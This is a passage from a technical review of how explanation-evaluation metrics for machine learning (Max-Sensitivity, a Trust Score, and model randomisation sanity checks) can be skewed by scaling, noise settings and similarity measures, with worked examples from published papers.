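| *VARSHAP* | Max-Sensitivity | 10 | Lower bound 0.02 |
| Pereira and colleagues | Max- and Avg-Sensitivity | 20 | Lower bound 0.01, upper bound 0.05 |
| Ralinirina and colleagues | Their own measure | 10 | Gaussian, standard deviation 0.1 |

If Pereira and colleagues drew the noise between their two bounds, they increased every feature in every copy and never tested a decrease.

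*VARSHAP* took its initial settings from the original publications and an earlier benchmark. The researchers then adjusted them to get an "appropriate distribution of scores", which took about 200 hours of processor time. Nothing suggests that they did this to favour their own method, and a metric that gives every method the same score is useless. But readers cannot tell how many settings they tried or whether the rankings changed as they adjusted them.

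The choice of metric certainly changed the rankings. The paper compared eight configurations of three methods, and reported the average rank of each across models and datasets. Here are four of them, with low ranks being good:

| Method | Local Lipschitz estimate | Max-Sensitivity | Relative input stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARSHAP, noise scale 0.3 | 2.29 | 1.71 | 6.86 |
| VARSHAP, noise scale 1.0 | 2.14 | 3.29 | 5.86 |
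| KernelSHAP, sampled data | 4.14 | 2.29 | 5.43 |
| LIME, sparsity 1.5 | 7.43 | 7.00 | 2.71 |

The paper's conclusion that VARSHAP excels in robustness holds for the first two metrics, but on relative input stability, one version of VARSHAP came last out of the eight and a version of LIME came first. Relative stability divides each change in an attribution score by the score itself, so a tiny change in a score near zero counts as a large one. VARSHAP also did best on sparseness, which suggests that it gives many features scores near zero, and this could explain the reversal.

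The size of VARSHAP's scores may also explain part of its lead on Max-Sensitivity. On a linear model, VARSHAP's score for a feature is the feature's squared weight times the variance of the noise the method adds. Less noise makes every score smaller, so the scores can change less. VARSHAP's average ranks at noise scales of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 were 1.71, 2.71 and 3.29, which fits this explanation. Its ranks on the local Lipschitz estimate show no such trend, so score size may not be the full explanation.

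Published results also conflict on whether LIME or KernelSHAP is more robust. In *VARSHAP*, LIME did much worse than KernelSHAP on Max-Sensitivity. In the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, LIME did much better. For correct predictions by models in the second-highest performance band, its mean Avg-Sensitivity was 0.181, against 1.362 for KernelSHAP. The datasets, models and settings of both methods differed, so both results may be correct. An author could therefore cite a published benchmark to support calling either method more stable.

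### Randomness in the explanation method

LIME and KernelSHAP draw random samples to compute an explanation, so either method can give different explanations of the same input when run twice. A robustness metric counts this difference as instability, even if the evaluator adds no noise.

This may account for much of KernelSHAP's poor results in the tabular benchmark. Pereira and colleagues gave it 200 samples per explanation, while their datasets had 93 features on average and one had 1,776. A regression with 200 samples cannot determine 1,776 separate scores. Taking more samples would probably reduce the movement in the scores. Fixing the random seed, so that the method uses the same samples for the original and every noisy copy, would probably reduce it too, but would not improve the explanation that a user sees.

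The same benchmark shows that scores can depend on details outside the formula. When both are measured on the same noisy copies, an explanation's maximum movement can't be smaller than its average movement. Yet LIME's mean Max-Sensitivity was lower than its mean Avg-Sensitivity, both for correct predictions by the best-performing models (0.344 versus 0.374) and for predictions that all the models got wrong (0.360 versus 0.438). The two metrics must have used different noise, different random samples inside LIME, or different scaling.

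### Why random noise misses the worst case

Max-Sensitivity is meant to measure the worst case, but a random search gives only a lower bound on it. Testing more noisy copies of the input can raise the maximum but never reduce it, so an evaluator who tests fewer copies tends to get a lower, and therefore better, score.

Testing more copies may not help much either. Suppose the explanation for the same 784-pixel image reacts only to overall brightness, and moves by 28 times the average change per pixel. If every pixel brightens by 0.02, the explanation moves by 0.56. Random noise brightens some pixels and darkens others, so the changes nearly cancel out, and a typical noisy copy moves the explanation by about 0.01. The largest movement would be about 0.02 in 10 copies and about 0.03 in 200, which is still less than a fifteenth of the worst case.

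Only testing can show how often real explanations behave like this. Attackers who optimise the noise, instead of drawing it at random, search for these directions. A low Max-Sensitivity from 10 random copies is therefore reasonable evidence that an explanation is stable under ordinary noise, such as noise from a camera sensor, but weak evidence that it is stable under noise somebody has chosen.

### Constant and smoothed explanations

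The easiest way to get a perfect robustness score is to ignore the input. If the explanation φ(x) is the same for every input x, then φ(x′) − φ(x) is always zero, so Max-Sensitivity, Avg-Sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate are zero whatever the noise settings. The relative measures are zero too, as long as none of the attribution scores is zero. Yeh and colleagues recognised this when they introduced Max-Sensitivity, and called the constant explanation that optimises it vacuous. They intended the metric to be used alongside a measure of faithfulness.

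A constant explanation can be correct: for the function 3a + b, the slope scores are 3 and 1 at every input. The robustness metric rates them the same as a fixed picture of a circle returned for every image.

Smoothing an explanation can make it score as more robust. A method author smooths an explanation by averaging it over many noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does with gradients. For example, the model f = |a| has a slope of 1 when a is positive and −1 when a is negative, so if the noise in a robustness test moves a from 0.01 to −0.01, the slope changes by 2. If the slope is first averaged over uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.1 at a = 0.01 and −0.1 at a = −0.01, a change of only 0.2. With smoothing noise between −1 and 1, the change is 0.02.

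In general, a smoothed explanation moves by the average of the movements at many nearby points. This average cannot be larger than the largest movement, and movements in opposite directions cancel out. However, the smoothed score describes a neighbourhood rather than a single point. In the example, it is 0.1 where the actual slope is 1.

If the gradient at a point is mostly noise, the average gradient over its neighbourhood may describe the model better. Yeh and colleagues argued that the right amount of smoothing can improve both sensitivity and faithfulness. But you can't tell from the robustness score alone when to stop smoothing.

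Benchmarks contain some results that fit this pattern. LIME was the most stable method in the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues on Max-Sensitivity, but for correct predictions it had the lowest average faithfulness in every performance band. On a scale from −1 to 1, these averages ranged from −0.08 to 0.28, against 0.28 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP and 0.81 to 0.94 for Feature Ablation. (Pereira and colleagues note that Feature Ablation has an advantage here, since the faithfulness metric perturbs features in much the same way.)

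They think LIME may have used too narrow a neighbourhood to learn much about the model. Its kernel width was 0.1, so with the usual formula, a sample at a distance of 1 would have a weight of about e⁻⁵⁰, or practically zero. LIME also used ridge regression, which pulls its scores towards zero when the data carry little weight. If that happened here, LIME would have looked stable because its scores were all close to zero.

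The pattern has exceptions. In *DocXEval*, two methods based on a network's attention weights, Attention Rollout and Raw Attention, were clearly the most robust. Attention Rollout also had some of the worst complexity scores, which means it spread importance over many features. But Raw Attention was also among the best on faithfulness, so a highly robust explanation is not necessarily uninformative.

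Method developers could also lower the scores without changing how an explanation ranks the features. Multiplying every attribution score by 0.001 divides the local Lipschitz estimate by 1,000, and does the same to Max-Sensitivity unless the metric divides by the size of the explanation. Adding 1,000 to every attribution score lowers the metrics that do divide by size, including the relative measures, because the same change in attribution is then a tiny percentage of each score. Neither manipulation affects the area under a deletion curve, so reporting that area next to a robustness score would not reveal it. Both manipulations follow from the formulas, but no published case of their use seems to exist.

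### Two tests with known answers

One way to check a robustness metric is to apply it where the right answer is known. *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) introduces two such tests for Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity.

The Perfect Explanation Test used a decision tree trained on 50,000 synthetic images of simple shapes over textured backgrounds. A decision tree makes a prediction by following a path of yes-or-no questions, here about single pixels, so the explanation can be read directly from the path. The expected score was 0, and both metrics gave 0.000.

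For the Random Output Test, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues replaced the explanation with Gaussian noise and the prediction with a random number between 0 and 1. They expected a score of 1.0, which means no robustness. Max-Sensitivity gave 0.011 and Avg-Sensitivity gave 0.010, scores that indicate almost perfect stability. They concluded that the metrics are unreliable.

The result is striking, but the paper's explanation for it does not work. The paper claims that the metrics hide the lack of robustness because they only consider noisy copies whose predictions are close to the original prediction. But its formulas limit the distance between inputs, not between predictions. Even if the code did drop copies with different predictions, the explanations of the remaining copies would still be random and differ greatly from the original explanation.

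The expected value of 1.0 is also doubtful, because neither metric has an upper limit. Two independent maps of Gaussian noise with d pixels and a standard deviation of 1 differ by about √(2d), which is about 40 for 784 pixels. No image size would bring this down to 0.011, so the code must have included some scaling that is missing from the formulas.

Dividing by the length of the input, as Quantus does, would explain the numbers. If a typical pixel has the value m, an image with d pixels has a length of about m√d. Dividing √(2d) by m√d gives √2/m, regardless of the number of pixels. This equals 0.011 when m is about 129, which is close to 127.5, the midpoint of the 0 to 255 scale that many image files use for brightness. So the random explanations may have scored 0.011 only because nobody rescaled the pixels to run from 0 to 1. With rescaled pixels, the score would have been almost 3.

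The other test would then have been nearly impossible to fail. The tree's attribution scores are changes in an impurity measure and are usually less than one, so after division by an image length in the thousands, even a complete change in the explanation would round to 0.000. This matters because a decision tree's explanation should change when noise pushes a pixel across one of the tree's thresholds, since the prediction then follows a different path.

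All this is an inference from the published figures. The paper does not report the radius, the number of noisy copies or any normalisation, so someone would have to check the code to know whether the inference is right. If it is, the test found a fault in the scaling rather than in the idea behind Max-Sensitivity. It would also mean that a raw score of 0.011 does not prove stability.

A later paper, *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems for Health* (Amengual-Alcover, Jaume-i-Capó and colleagues, 2025), reports applying the two tests to more metrics and finding that only the local Lipschitz estimate passed both, but it does not give the scores. The result would make sense if scaling caused the earlier failure, because this metric divides by the size of the noise rather than the size of the image. For random explanations and noise with a standard deviation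 of 0.2, the estimate would be about √2/0.2, or 7.

Amengual-Alcover and colleagues then used the metric as one step in evaluating a medical system that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays and uses Grad-CAM to explain its predictions. They treated 0 as the best possible score and 1 as the worst, and accepted anything in the best 10% of that range. The mean score was 0.082, so the system went on to the next step, in which medical specialists rated how far they trusted it. The specialists did not fully trust it, and the researchers concluded that it was not yet suitable for real-world use.

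The robustness pass mark of 0.1 is hard to justify. The local Lipschitz estimate has no upper limit, so 1 is not the worst possible score and 0.1 is not a natural threshold. Storing the X-rays with pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, and increasing the noise to match, would divide the score by 255. Some images must also have failed, because the standard deviation of the scores was 0.108, and it could not have been more than about 0.05 if every score had been between 0 and 0.1.

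### A Trust Score that favours empty explanations

Since a constant explanation can get a perfect robustness score, it seems sensible to combine robustness with faithfulness. Ralinirina and colleagues do this with a Trust Score, which they present as a step towards certifying explanations. They tested it on a dataset with 253 records and 83 features, including rainfall, rice production and market prices. They used three kinds of model to predict the level of chronic malnutrition, and explained the predictions with LIME and SHAP, a family of methods that includes KernelSHAP and a faster version for tree models, TreeSHAP.

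To measure robustness, they rescale each explanation so that its scores add up to 1. They then compare it with the explanations of 10 noisy copies, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence D, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical:

R = 1 − the average D between the original explanation and each noisy one

For fidelity, their name for faithfulness, they replace the top k features with average values and record the model's output f before and after:

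F = 1 − |f(before) − f(after)| / |f(before)|, averaged over k = 3, 5, 10, 41 and 82

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The Trust Score is T = 0.5R + 0.5F, although users can change the weights.

A constant explanation gets R = 1, because D is zero for every copy. For some very confident predictions of XGBoost, one of the tree-based models, TreeSHAP gave every feature a score of zero. All-zero scores cannot be rescaled to add up to 1, so the first version of the calculation failed. Ralinirina and colleagues fixed this by adding 0.0000000001 to every score, so that an all-zero explanation becomes 83 equal scores after rescaling. If the noisy copies also have all-zero explanations, the rescaled scores are identical and R is 1.

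With this fix, XGBoost with SHAP had a robustness score of 0.978, the highest of the six original combinations of model and method. According to the paper, the framework detects when explanations become uninformative. The crash revealed this problem, but after the fix the framework gave the uninformative explanations a high score.

Fidelity should correct for this, but its formula is reversed. According to the paper, a fidelity near 1 means that removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction, but F is exactly 1 when removing them changes nothing, because f(before) then equals f(after). The published Trust Scores match the formula, so the researchers evidently used it as written.

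For the neural network, LIME's fidelity with three features removed was 0.984. The researchers conclude that these features were important, but the formula implies that removing them changed the output by only 1.6%. For XGBoost, fidelity was about 0.62 however many features they removed, which they attribute to overconfidence. Under the formula, this means that removing three features changed the output by about 38% and removing 79 more added almost nothing, possibly because both methods had found the few features that mattered.

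Replacing F with 1 − F makes a high score mean what the paper intends. The published tables contain enough information to recalculate the results:

| Model and method | Published Trust Score | With fidelity reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.850 | 0.552 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.812 | 0.427 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.799 | 0.679 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.756 | 0.443 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.729 | 0.465 |
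| XGBoost, LIME | 0.640 | 0.518 |

LIME on the neural network falls from second place to last, and LIME on XGBoost rises from last to third. SHAP on XGBoost takes first place, partly because of a robustness score that may include all-zero explanations. So reversing the fidelity formula does not solve the problem with constant explanations.

The Trust Score, as published, would be easy to manipulate. Suppose a model does not use 41 of the 83 features, and an "explanation" always lists those 41 first. It gets R = 1 because it never changes, and F = 1 for the first four values of k because removing unused features does not affect the model's output. If F is 0.757 for the last value, as it was for the random forest, the Trust Score is about 0.98. The highest Trust Score in the paper is 0.871, for a more heavily regularised random forest with SHAP.

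Changing the weights can also change the ranking. Ralinirina and colleagues suggest giving robustness more than half the weight for non-technical audiences. On their published figures, a weight above about 70% puts XGBoost with SHAP ahead of the random forest with SHAP.

A model's owner could also raise the score by making the model less responsive to its inputs. When the researchers regularised the neural network, its AUC (a measure of how well it separates the classes, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.999 to 0.888, but its Trust Score with SHAP rose from 0.729 to 0.807. A model that gives the same output for every input would get a perfect Trust Score. SHAP would correctly give every feature a score of zero, so R would be 1, and removing features would not change the output, so F would also be 1.

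## How the model randomisation test works and which choices change its verdict

A robustness metric changes only the input, so it cannot reveal that an explanation is unrelated to the model. For example, an edge detector, which is an image filter that traces sharp changes in brightness, uses no model, but its output looks much like some attribution maps. Randomisation tests can catch such cases because they change the model. If a network with random weights produces the same map as the trained network, the map cannot show what the trained network has learned.

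### The algorithm

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). For one image and one class, the evaluator takes these steps:

1. Explain the trained network's output for the class.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers.
3. Explain the output for the same image and class again.
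4. Measure how similar the new map is to the original.
5. Randomise the next layer as well, and repeat until no trained weights remain.

In cascading randomisation, the evaluator randomises the model's layers cumulatively, starting from the output layer. In independent randomisation, the evaluator randomises one layer at a time and restores its trained weights before moving to the next. In both versions, high similarity between the explanations produced before and after randomisation counts against the explanation method.

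Suppose randomising the weights changes the model from f = 3a + b to f = −2a + 0.5b. The slope scores change from (3, 1) to (−2, 0.5), and the contribution scores at a = 1 and b = 5 change from (3, 5) to (−2, 2.5). An explanation that copied the input would fail the test because it would be (1, 5) for both models.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, which they randomised in 17 blocks. They also used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on MNIST digits and FashionMNIST clothing. They drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results. They compared maps in four ways:

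- Spearman rank correlation of the signed scores, which compares how two maps rank the pixels
- Spearman rank correlation of the absolute scores
- SSIM, which compares small patches of the two maps
- the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the edges in each map

The cascading test produced three kinds of result:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changed, so the method passed |
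| Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM (its product with Grad-CAM) | The map hardly changed, so the method failed |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient multiplied by input | The signed correlation fell to about zero, but the other three measures stayed high |

In the third group, the outline of a bird in one photograph remained visible after several blocks of weights were randomised. Guided Backpropagation could fail completely, giving virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained and randomised versions of a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray.

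Adebayo and colleagues set no numerical pass mark, and their verdicts do not follow from any one measure. On Inception v3, the SSIM curve for Grad-CAM was at the top of the graph with those for Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, so an evaluator who reported only SSIM would have failed Grad-CAM too.

### Randomising the labels or the class

The same paper introduced the data randomisation test, which checks whether an explanation depends on what the network learned from its labels. The evaluator shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may have the label 7, and trains a second network of the same design on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, although it did no better than chance on new images. They compared its explanations with those of the normally trained network. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM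 maps changed. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and many Integrated Gradients scores changed sign, but the digit stayed visible.

Data randomisation requires training another network, which limits where people use it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) studied networks that locate objects in images. They ran the MPRT on detectors trained on COCO, a large set of everyday scenes, but used a smaller set of marine debris images for data randomisation because training on COCO takes so long. They stopped training when the detector reached 80% precision on the random labels, so the evaluator also chooses when to stop.

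In the random logit test, which Sixt and colleagues proposed in 2020, the evaluator explains the network's scores for the correct class and for another class, then compares the two maps. The test doesn't require randomising the network's weights or retraining it. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of remote sensing images, uses SSIM to compare the maps and warns that the result may be misleading when labels depend on one another. If two classes share much of their evidence, even a good method may give them similar maps. An evaluator could therefore make the test harder to pass by comparing "spaniel" with "retriever", or easier by choosing "teapot" as the other class.

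In some two-class models, the score for one class is the negative of the score for the other. If the first score is 3a + b, the second is −3a − b, and the slope scores are (3, 1) and (−3, −1). These slope scores are opposites, but an evaluator who takes absolute values will find them identical.

### Signed or absolute scores

The same thing can happen in the MPRT. Suppose the explanation of a trained network is (4, −3, 2, −1), where positive scores are evidence for the class and negative scores are evidence against it. The table shows two possible explanations after randomisation.

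| New scores | Rank correlation of signed scores | Rank correlation of absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| (−4, 3, −2, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| (−4, −3, 2, 1) | −0.2 | 1 |

In the top row, all the evidence for the class has become evidence against it, and vice versa. With absolute values, neither row shows any change.

This choice caused an early dispute about Integrated Gradients. A workshop paper from the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that explanations were similar for networks with random weights and networks with learned weights. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, replied that two choices in the analysis caused this result. They helped invent Integrated Gradients, so they had a stake in the dispute, but their argument is easy to check.

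One choice was to take absolute values. The other was to include pixels that must have a score of zero. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel zero whatever the network's weights are, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. If a share p of the scores are zero in both maps and the rest are unrelated positive numbers, the rank correlation works out at about

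3p / (3p + (1 − p)²).

This is 0.86 when half the scores are zero and 0.98 when 80% are, so two maps can look almost identical just because the digit has a black background.

Sundararajan and Taly recalculated the correlation on 50 images. Leaving out the black pixels reduced it from nearly 1 to about 0.4. Some correlation remained because Integrated Gradients multiplies a pixel's average gradient by its brightness, which stays the same when the weights change. Multiplying the images by random numbers instead of gradients gave an average correlation of 0.424. Restoring the signs of the scores reduced the correlation to 0.0, even with the black pixels included. The black pixels' zero scores then rank between the positive and negative scores, so agreement on them no longer raises the correlation.

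*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* responded to this criticism by reporting both the absolute and the signed version. Both are correct, but their relevance depends on how the scores are displayed. The absolute version is relevant to someone who sees a heatmap of absolute scores, because they could mistake the random network's map for the trained network's. If the display shows positive and negative scores in different colours, the signed version is more relevant, although Sundararajan and Taly concede that nobody knew how viewers would interpret the difference.

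### Normalisation and the similarity measure

Adebayo and colleagues rescaled each map to the range from −1 to 1, which removes differences in overall size. They thought this would not affect how people perceive the map. Sundararajan and Taly objected that these differences carry information. By completeness, the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores depends on the network's output, and this sum approached zero as they randomised the network. Rescaling a faint map to full strength hides that change.

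Rescaling doesn't change a rank correlation, but it can reverse an SSIM result. Ignoring two small constants, the SSIM of two patches with the same pattern is the product of two factors of the form 2pq / (p² + q²), where p and q are the patches' average scores in one factor and the spreads of their scores in the other. If randomisation makes a map 100 times fainter without changing its pattern, each factor is about 0.02 and the SSIM is about 0.0004, which almost perfectly passes the test. After rescaling, the maps are identical and the SSIM is 1, which fails the test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) rescales maps before computing SSIM, but shows that random noise still gets a very good score.

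Cosine similarity has a different weakness, which is that when all the scores are positive, it can be close to 1 even for maps that rank the pixels in opposite orders. For (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) it is 0.99, while the rank correlation is −1. In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) compared 3,600 maps from medical image classifiers before and after converting the networks to low-precision arithmetic. The average cosine similarity was 0.99996, but the top 10% of patches overlapped by 97%, a small version of the same gap. This was not a randomisation test, because the conversion was supposed to preserve the maps, but an evaluator who used cosine similarity in such a test could easily miss a real change.

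Researchers may distrust a metric even when it gives an explanation method a nearly perfect score. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) reports Grad-CAM's scores on the MPRT and two modified versions of it, where lower is better. The scores were zero or very small for all three networks, yet the paper concludes that these metrics are unsuitable for Grad-CAM.

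### Which layers to randomise

An evaluator can randomise the whole network at once, work through it from output to input or from input to output, or randomise single layers. Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, tried three of these options on their own method, an adaptation of RISE that explains why a network treats two items as similar or different. They shuffled the weights in 16 layers of a VGG16 network and calculated signed rank correlations for one pair of images, a bee and a fly. The averages in this table come from their layer-by-layer results.

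| Order | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the output, cumulative | −0.27 | 0.28 | −0.10 |
| From the input, cumulative | −0.18 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| One layer at a time | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.44 |

Meijer and Bos conclude that the explanation depends strongly on the model, and point out that all three orders gave low correlations at the first layer. But shuffling only the fourth layer left a correlation of 0.92. An author who wanted to promote the method could report the results from either cumulative order, while a critic could report the single-layer results.

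Most of the variation in the cumulative rows may be due to chance. The masks are 8 × 8, so each map has roughly 64 independent values, and two unrelated maps of this size would often have a correlation of 0.1 or 0.2 in either direction. Testing more images would reduce this uncertainty.

The evaluator must also turn the results for all the layers into a verdict. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), which evaluates explanations of time series, averages the SSIM over every step of the cascade. In a ten-step cascade, method A might have a similarity of 0.9 for nine steps and 0 at the last, while method B has 0.2 throughout. B wins because it has the lower average, 0.2 against 0.81, but A wins if the evaluator uses only the fully randomised network.

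### Tasks that make a good method fail

If a picture contains only a digit, a network trained to recognise digits should respond to the digit, and a random network may too, because there is nothing else in the picture. A method that correctly explained both networks could then produce similar maps for them and fail the test.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this may explain the poor results of Guided Backpropagation. MNIST is the extreme case, but many ImageNet photographs also show a single object in the centre. They describe the problem as confounding: the task determines both which images the evaluator uses and what the trained network has learned. Their solution is to compare the trained and random networks on several tasks and average the differences:

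Λ(x) = the sum over tasks t of [S(x, model trained on t) − S(x, random model)] × P(t given x)

Here S is the map for image x and a particular model, and P is the probability of the task given that image. The original test is the special case that includes only ordinary tasks.

The problem Yona and Greenfeld identify may be one of generalisation rather than confounding, because a result on one task need not hold on another. The MPRT compares two models on the same image, and in their own causal diagram, holding the image fixed blocks the path through which the task could confound the comparison. Their argument still works, because one counterexample refutes the claim that a method never depends on the model.

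They built three tasks in which a trained network should respond to different parts of the image from a random one:

- **Half digits.** They deleted half of the digit in about 50% of MNIST images and trained a network to tell altered images from intact ones. They then explained its predictions for intact digits.
- **Digits with shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST image. One network learned to identify the addition and another learned to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
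- **Pairs of photographs.** They placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, one from each of two groups of five classes. The correct label was always the class from the first group, such as the espresso in a picture of an espresso and a baboon. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 network on these pairs until its accuracy was about 77%.

The plain gradient (vanilla backpropagation) and Guided Backpropagation both passed. In the tasks with two objects, their maps highlighted the object that determined the label. For the photographs, a random network and one without fine-tuning gave positive scores to both halves of the picture, while the fine-tuned network gave them only to the relevant half.

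Both methods passed because training made the network ignore an object that a random network still responds to. A network that identifies digits has to ignore the rectangle, and one that identifies shapes has to ignore the digit. Guided Backpropagation keeps enough signal to show which object the network uses. On an ordinary digit, the trained and random networks may both respond to the same strokes, in which case this difference does not appear.

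Yona and Greenfeld show example maps but give no similarity scores for a whole test set, and they designed the tasks so that the maps would differ. They acknowledge that the modified test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Their work also doesn't overturn the original finding for ordinary images, so someone debugging a digit classifier with Guided Backpropagation might still be unable to tell whether the network had learned anything. But a method's author or critic can now choose a published task according to whether Guided Backpropagation passes or fails on it.

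### Images, text and network design

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, tested two versions of Integrated Gradients. The usual version multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. The other omits this step, so the shape of the input has less influence on the map. On an Inception image network, the version without multiplication had roughly half the SSIM of the usual version. Its maps looked random from the third layer of the cascade onwards, while the usual version's maps still showed the image.

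On BERT, a language model they had trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, both versions changed as soon as they randomised a layer. They conclude that results for images do not necessarily carry over to text. Part of the difference arises because BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and they added up the scores over that list, so positive and negative scores could cancel out.

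The result also depends on the similarity measure. The main comparison uses SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. In the appendix, randomising the last layer also reduces the rank correlation for images to nearly zero, with or without the multiplication. By that measure, Integrated Gradients passes on both images and text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend that users compare explanations with and without the multiplication to see how much of a map comes from the input.

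The network's design can affect the verdict more than the explanation method does. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested four methods on three object detectors. They scored how much the maps changed, based on six visual features in 15 images, with higher scores being better.

| Method | EfficientDet-D0 | SSD | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Guided Backpropagation with SmoothGrad | 7 | 5 | 1 |
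| Integrated Gradients | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals at ReLU units. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so the method behaves like the gradient on that network. A researcher could make Guided Backpropagation pass the model randomisation test by running it on a network without ReLUs.

The low scores for Faster R-CNN came from a checkerboard pattern that appeared in the maps after randomisation. SSIM was also high for these maps, even though the pattern moved around the image. Padmanabhan and colleagues write in the text that all the methods passed on the detectors, but in the captions they write that Faster R-CNN failed. Without a pass mark, the same results can support either statement.

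How long a network has trained may also affect the score. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* tests CRAFT, a method that explains images through concepts, with a smoothed version of the MPRT. CRAFT's scores got worse as ResNet50 and ConvNeXt became more accurate, but showed no clear trend for VGG16. An author who used a less trained ResNet50 or ConvNeXt would probably report a better score.

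### What recent papers disclose

In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) use the MPRT to support a new image classifier with built-in explanations. They randomise the layers cumulatively from the output towards the input, and report rank and Pearson correlations. They do not report the number of images, the distribution of the random weights, the number of random draws or how, if at all, they normalised the maps.

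Jeanneret and colleagues describe both correlations as "absolute", which could mean that they correlated the absolute scores, or that they correlated the signed scores and then dropped the minus sign from the result. For the change from (4, −3, 2, −1) to (−4, −3, 2, 1), the first calculation gives a rank correlation of 1 and the second gives 0.2. They treat values below 0.5 as low enough to show that their maps reflect the model. But by that standard, Integrated Gradients would also pass on MNIST with absolute scores once the black pixels were removed, since its correlation was about 0.4.

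*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and uses 32 images with a single random seed. It defines the change as one minus the absolute correlation, so a complete reversal of signs counts as no change. The paper discloses that it used a dataset of pet photographs because this gave the highest interpretability scores in its experiments, so the result may not hold on other images.

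The test's abbreviation can also be misleading, because *xai_evals* (2025), a software library for evaluating explanations, uses "MPRT" to mean "Mean Pixelwise Robustness". It cites Adebayo and colleagues, but its metric perturbs individual pixels and measures the change in the model's output. A good score on this metric would not show that an explanation depends on the model's weights.

Wickstrøm and colleagues optimised the settings of faithfulness metrics to favour a particular method, but no published work appears to have done the same for a randomisation test. The studies of the MPRT show that its verdict can change, and the possibility of someone exploiting this deliberately is inferred from that. An attacker would hardly need to search for settings in the case of Integrated Gradients, because it passes on images under signed rank correlation and looks much worse under SSIM.

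## Why noise can pass the randomisation test and a faithful explanation can do badly

The more an explanation changes when an evaluator randomises the model, the better it scores on a randomisation test. But random noise is different every time someone generates it, so it can get an almost perfect score without containing any information about the model. An explanation that correctly describes both the trained and the randomised model can do worse, because the two models often still have a lot in common. Binder and colleagues analysed both problems in a 2022 preprint and published a revised version at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2023.

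### Two tests that disagree

They started from a conflict between two kinds of test. They compared Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP with three methods based on plain gradients, using three ImageNet networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0). They averaged the results over the first 1,000 images of the validation set.

The randomisation test reset the network in steps, from the final classification layer down towards the input, and compared the maps by SSIM. The faithfulness test took the 30 regions of each image with the highest average attribution, replaced them one after another with the matching patches from a blurred copy, and recorded how far the probability of the class fell.

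| Methods | Randomisation test | Occlusion test |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient multiplied by input, Integrated Gradients | Better | Worse |
| Guided Backpropagation, LRP | Worse | Better |

This conflict does not show which test is at fault. The occlusion test used only blurred patches, and in the MNIST results of Wickstrøm and colleagues, switching from uniform noise to blurring moved LRP from last place to first. The paper's authors acknowledge that replacing the patches with something else would give different measurements. Most of them had also helped to introduce LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome. Their mathematical arguments are stronger evidence against the randomisation test than this comparison.

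### Why noise gets a good score

Let A and B be patches at the same position in the maps for the trained and the randomised model. Their similarity is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C1) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C1) × (2σ_AB + C2) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C2)

Here μ is the average score in a patch, σ² is the variance, and C1 and C2 are small constants. The covariance σ_AB is positive when the pixels that score highly in one patch also score highly in the other. It is the only term that depends on whether the two patches have the same pattern.

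If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero on average. The first factor cannot be larger than 1, so the SSIM is then at most

C2 / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C2).

Theorem 1 in the paper states that, if the averages are fixed and covariance is never negative, maps with zero covariance have the lowest expected SSIM. For maps scaled from 0 to 1, the usual value of C2 is 0.0009. If the scores in both patches have a standard deviation of 0.2, each variance is 0.04, and with zero covariance SSIM is at most 0.0009 / 0.0809, or about 0.011. Identical maps have an SSIM of 1, and lower values are better in the randomisation test, so uninformative noise gets an almost perfect score.

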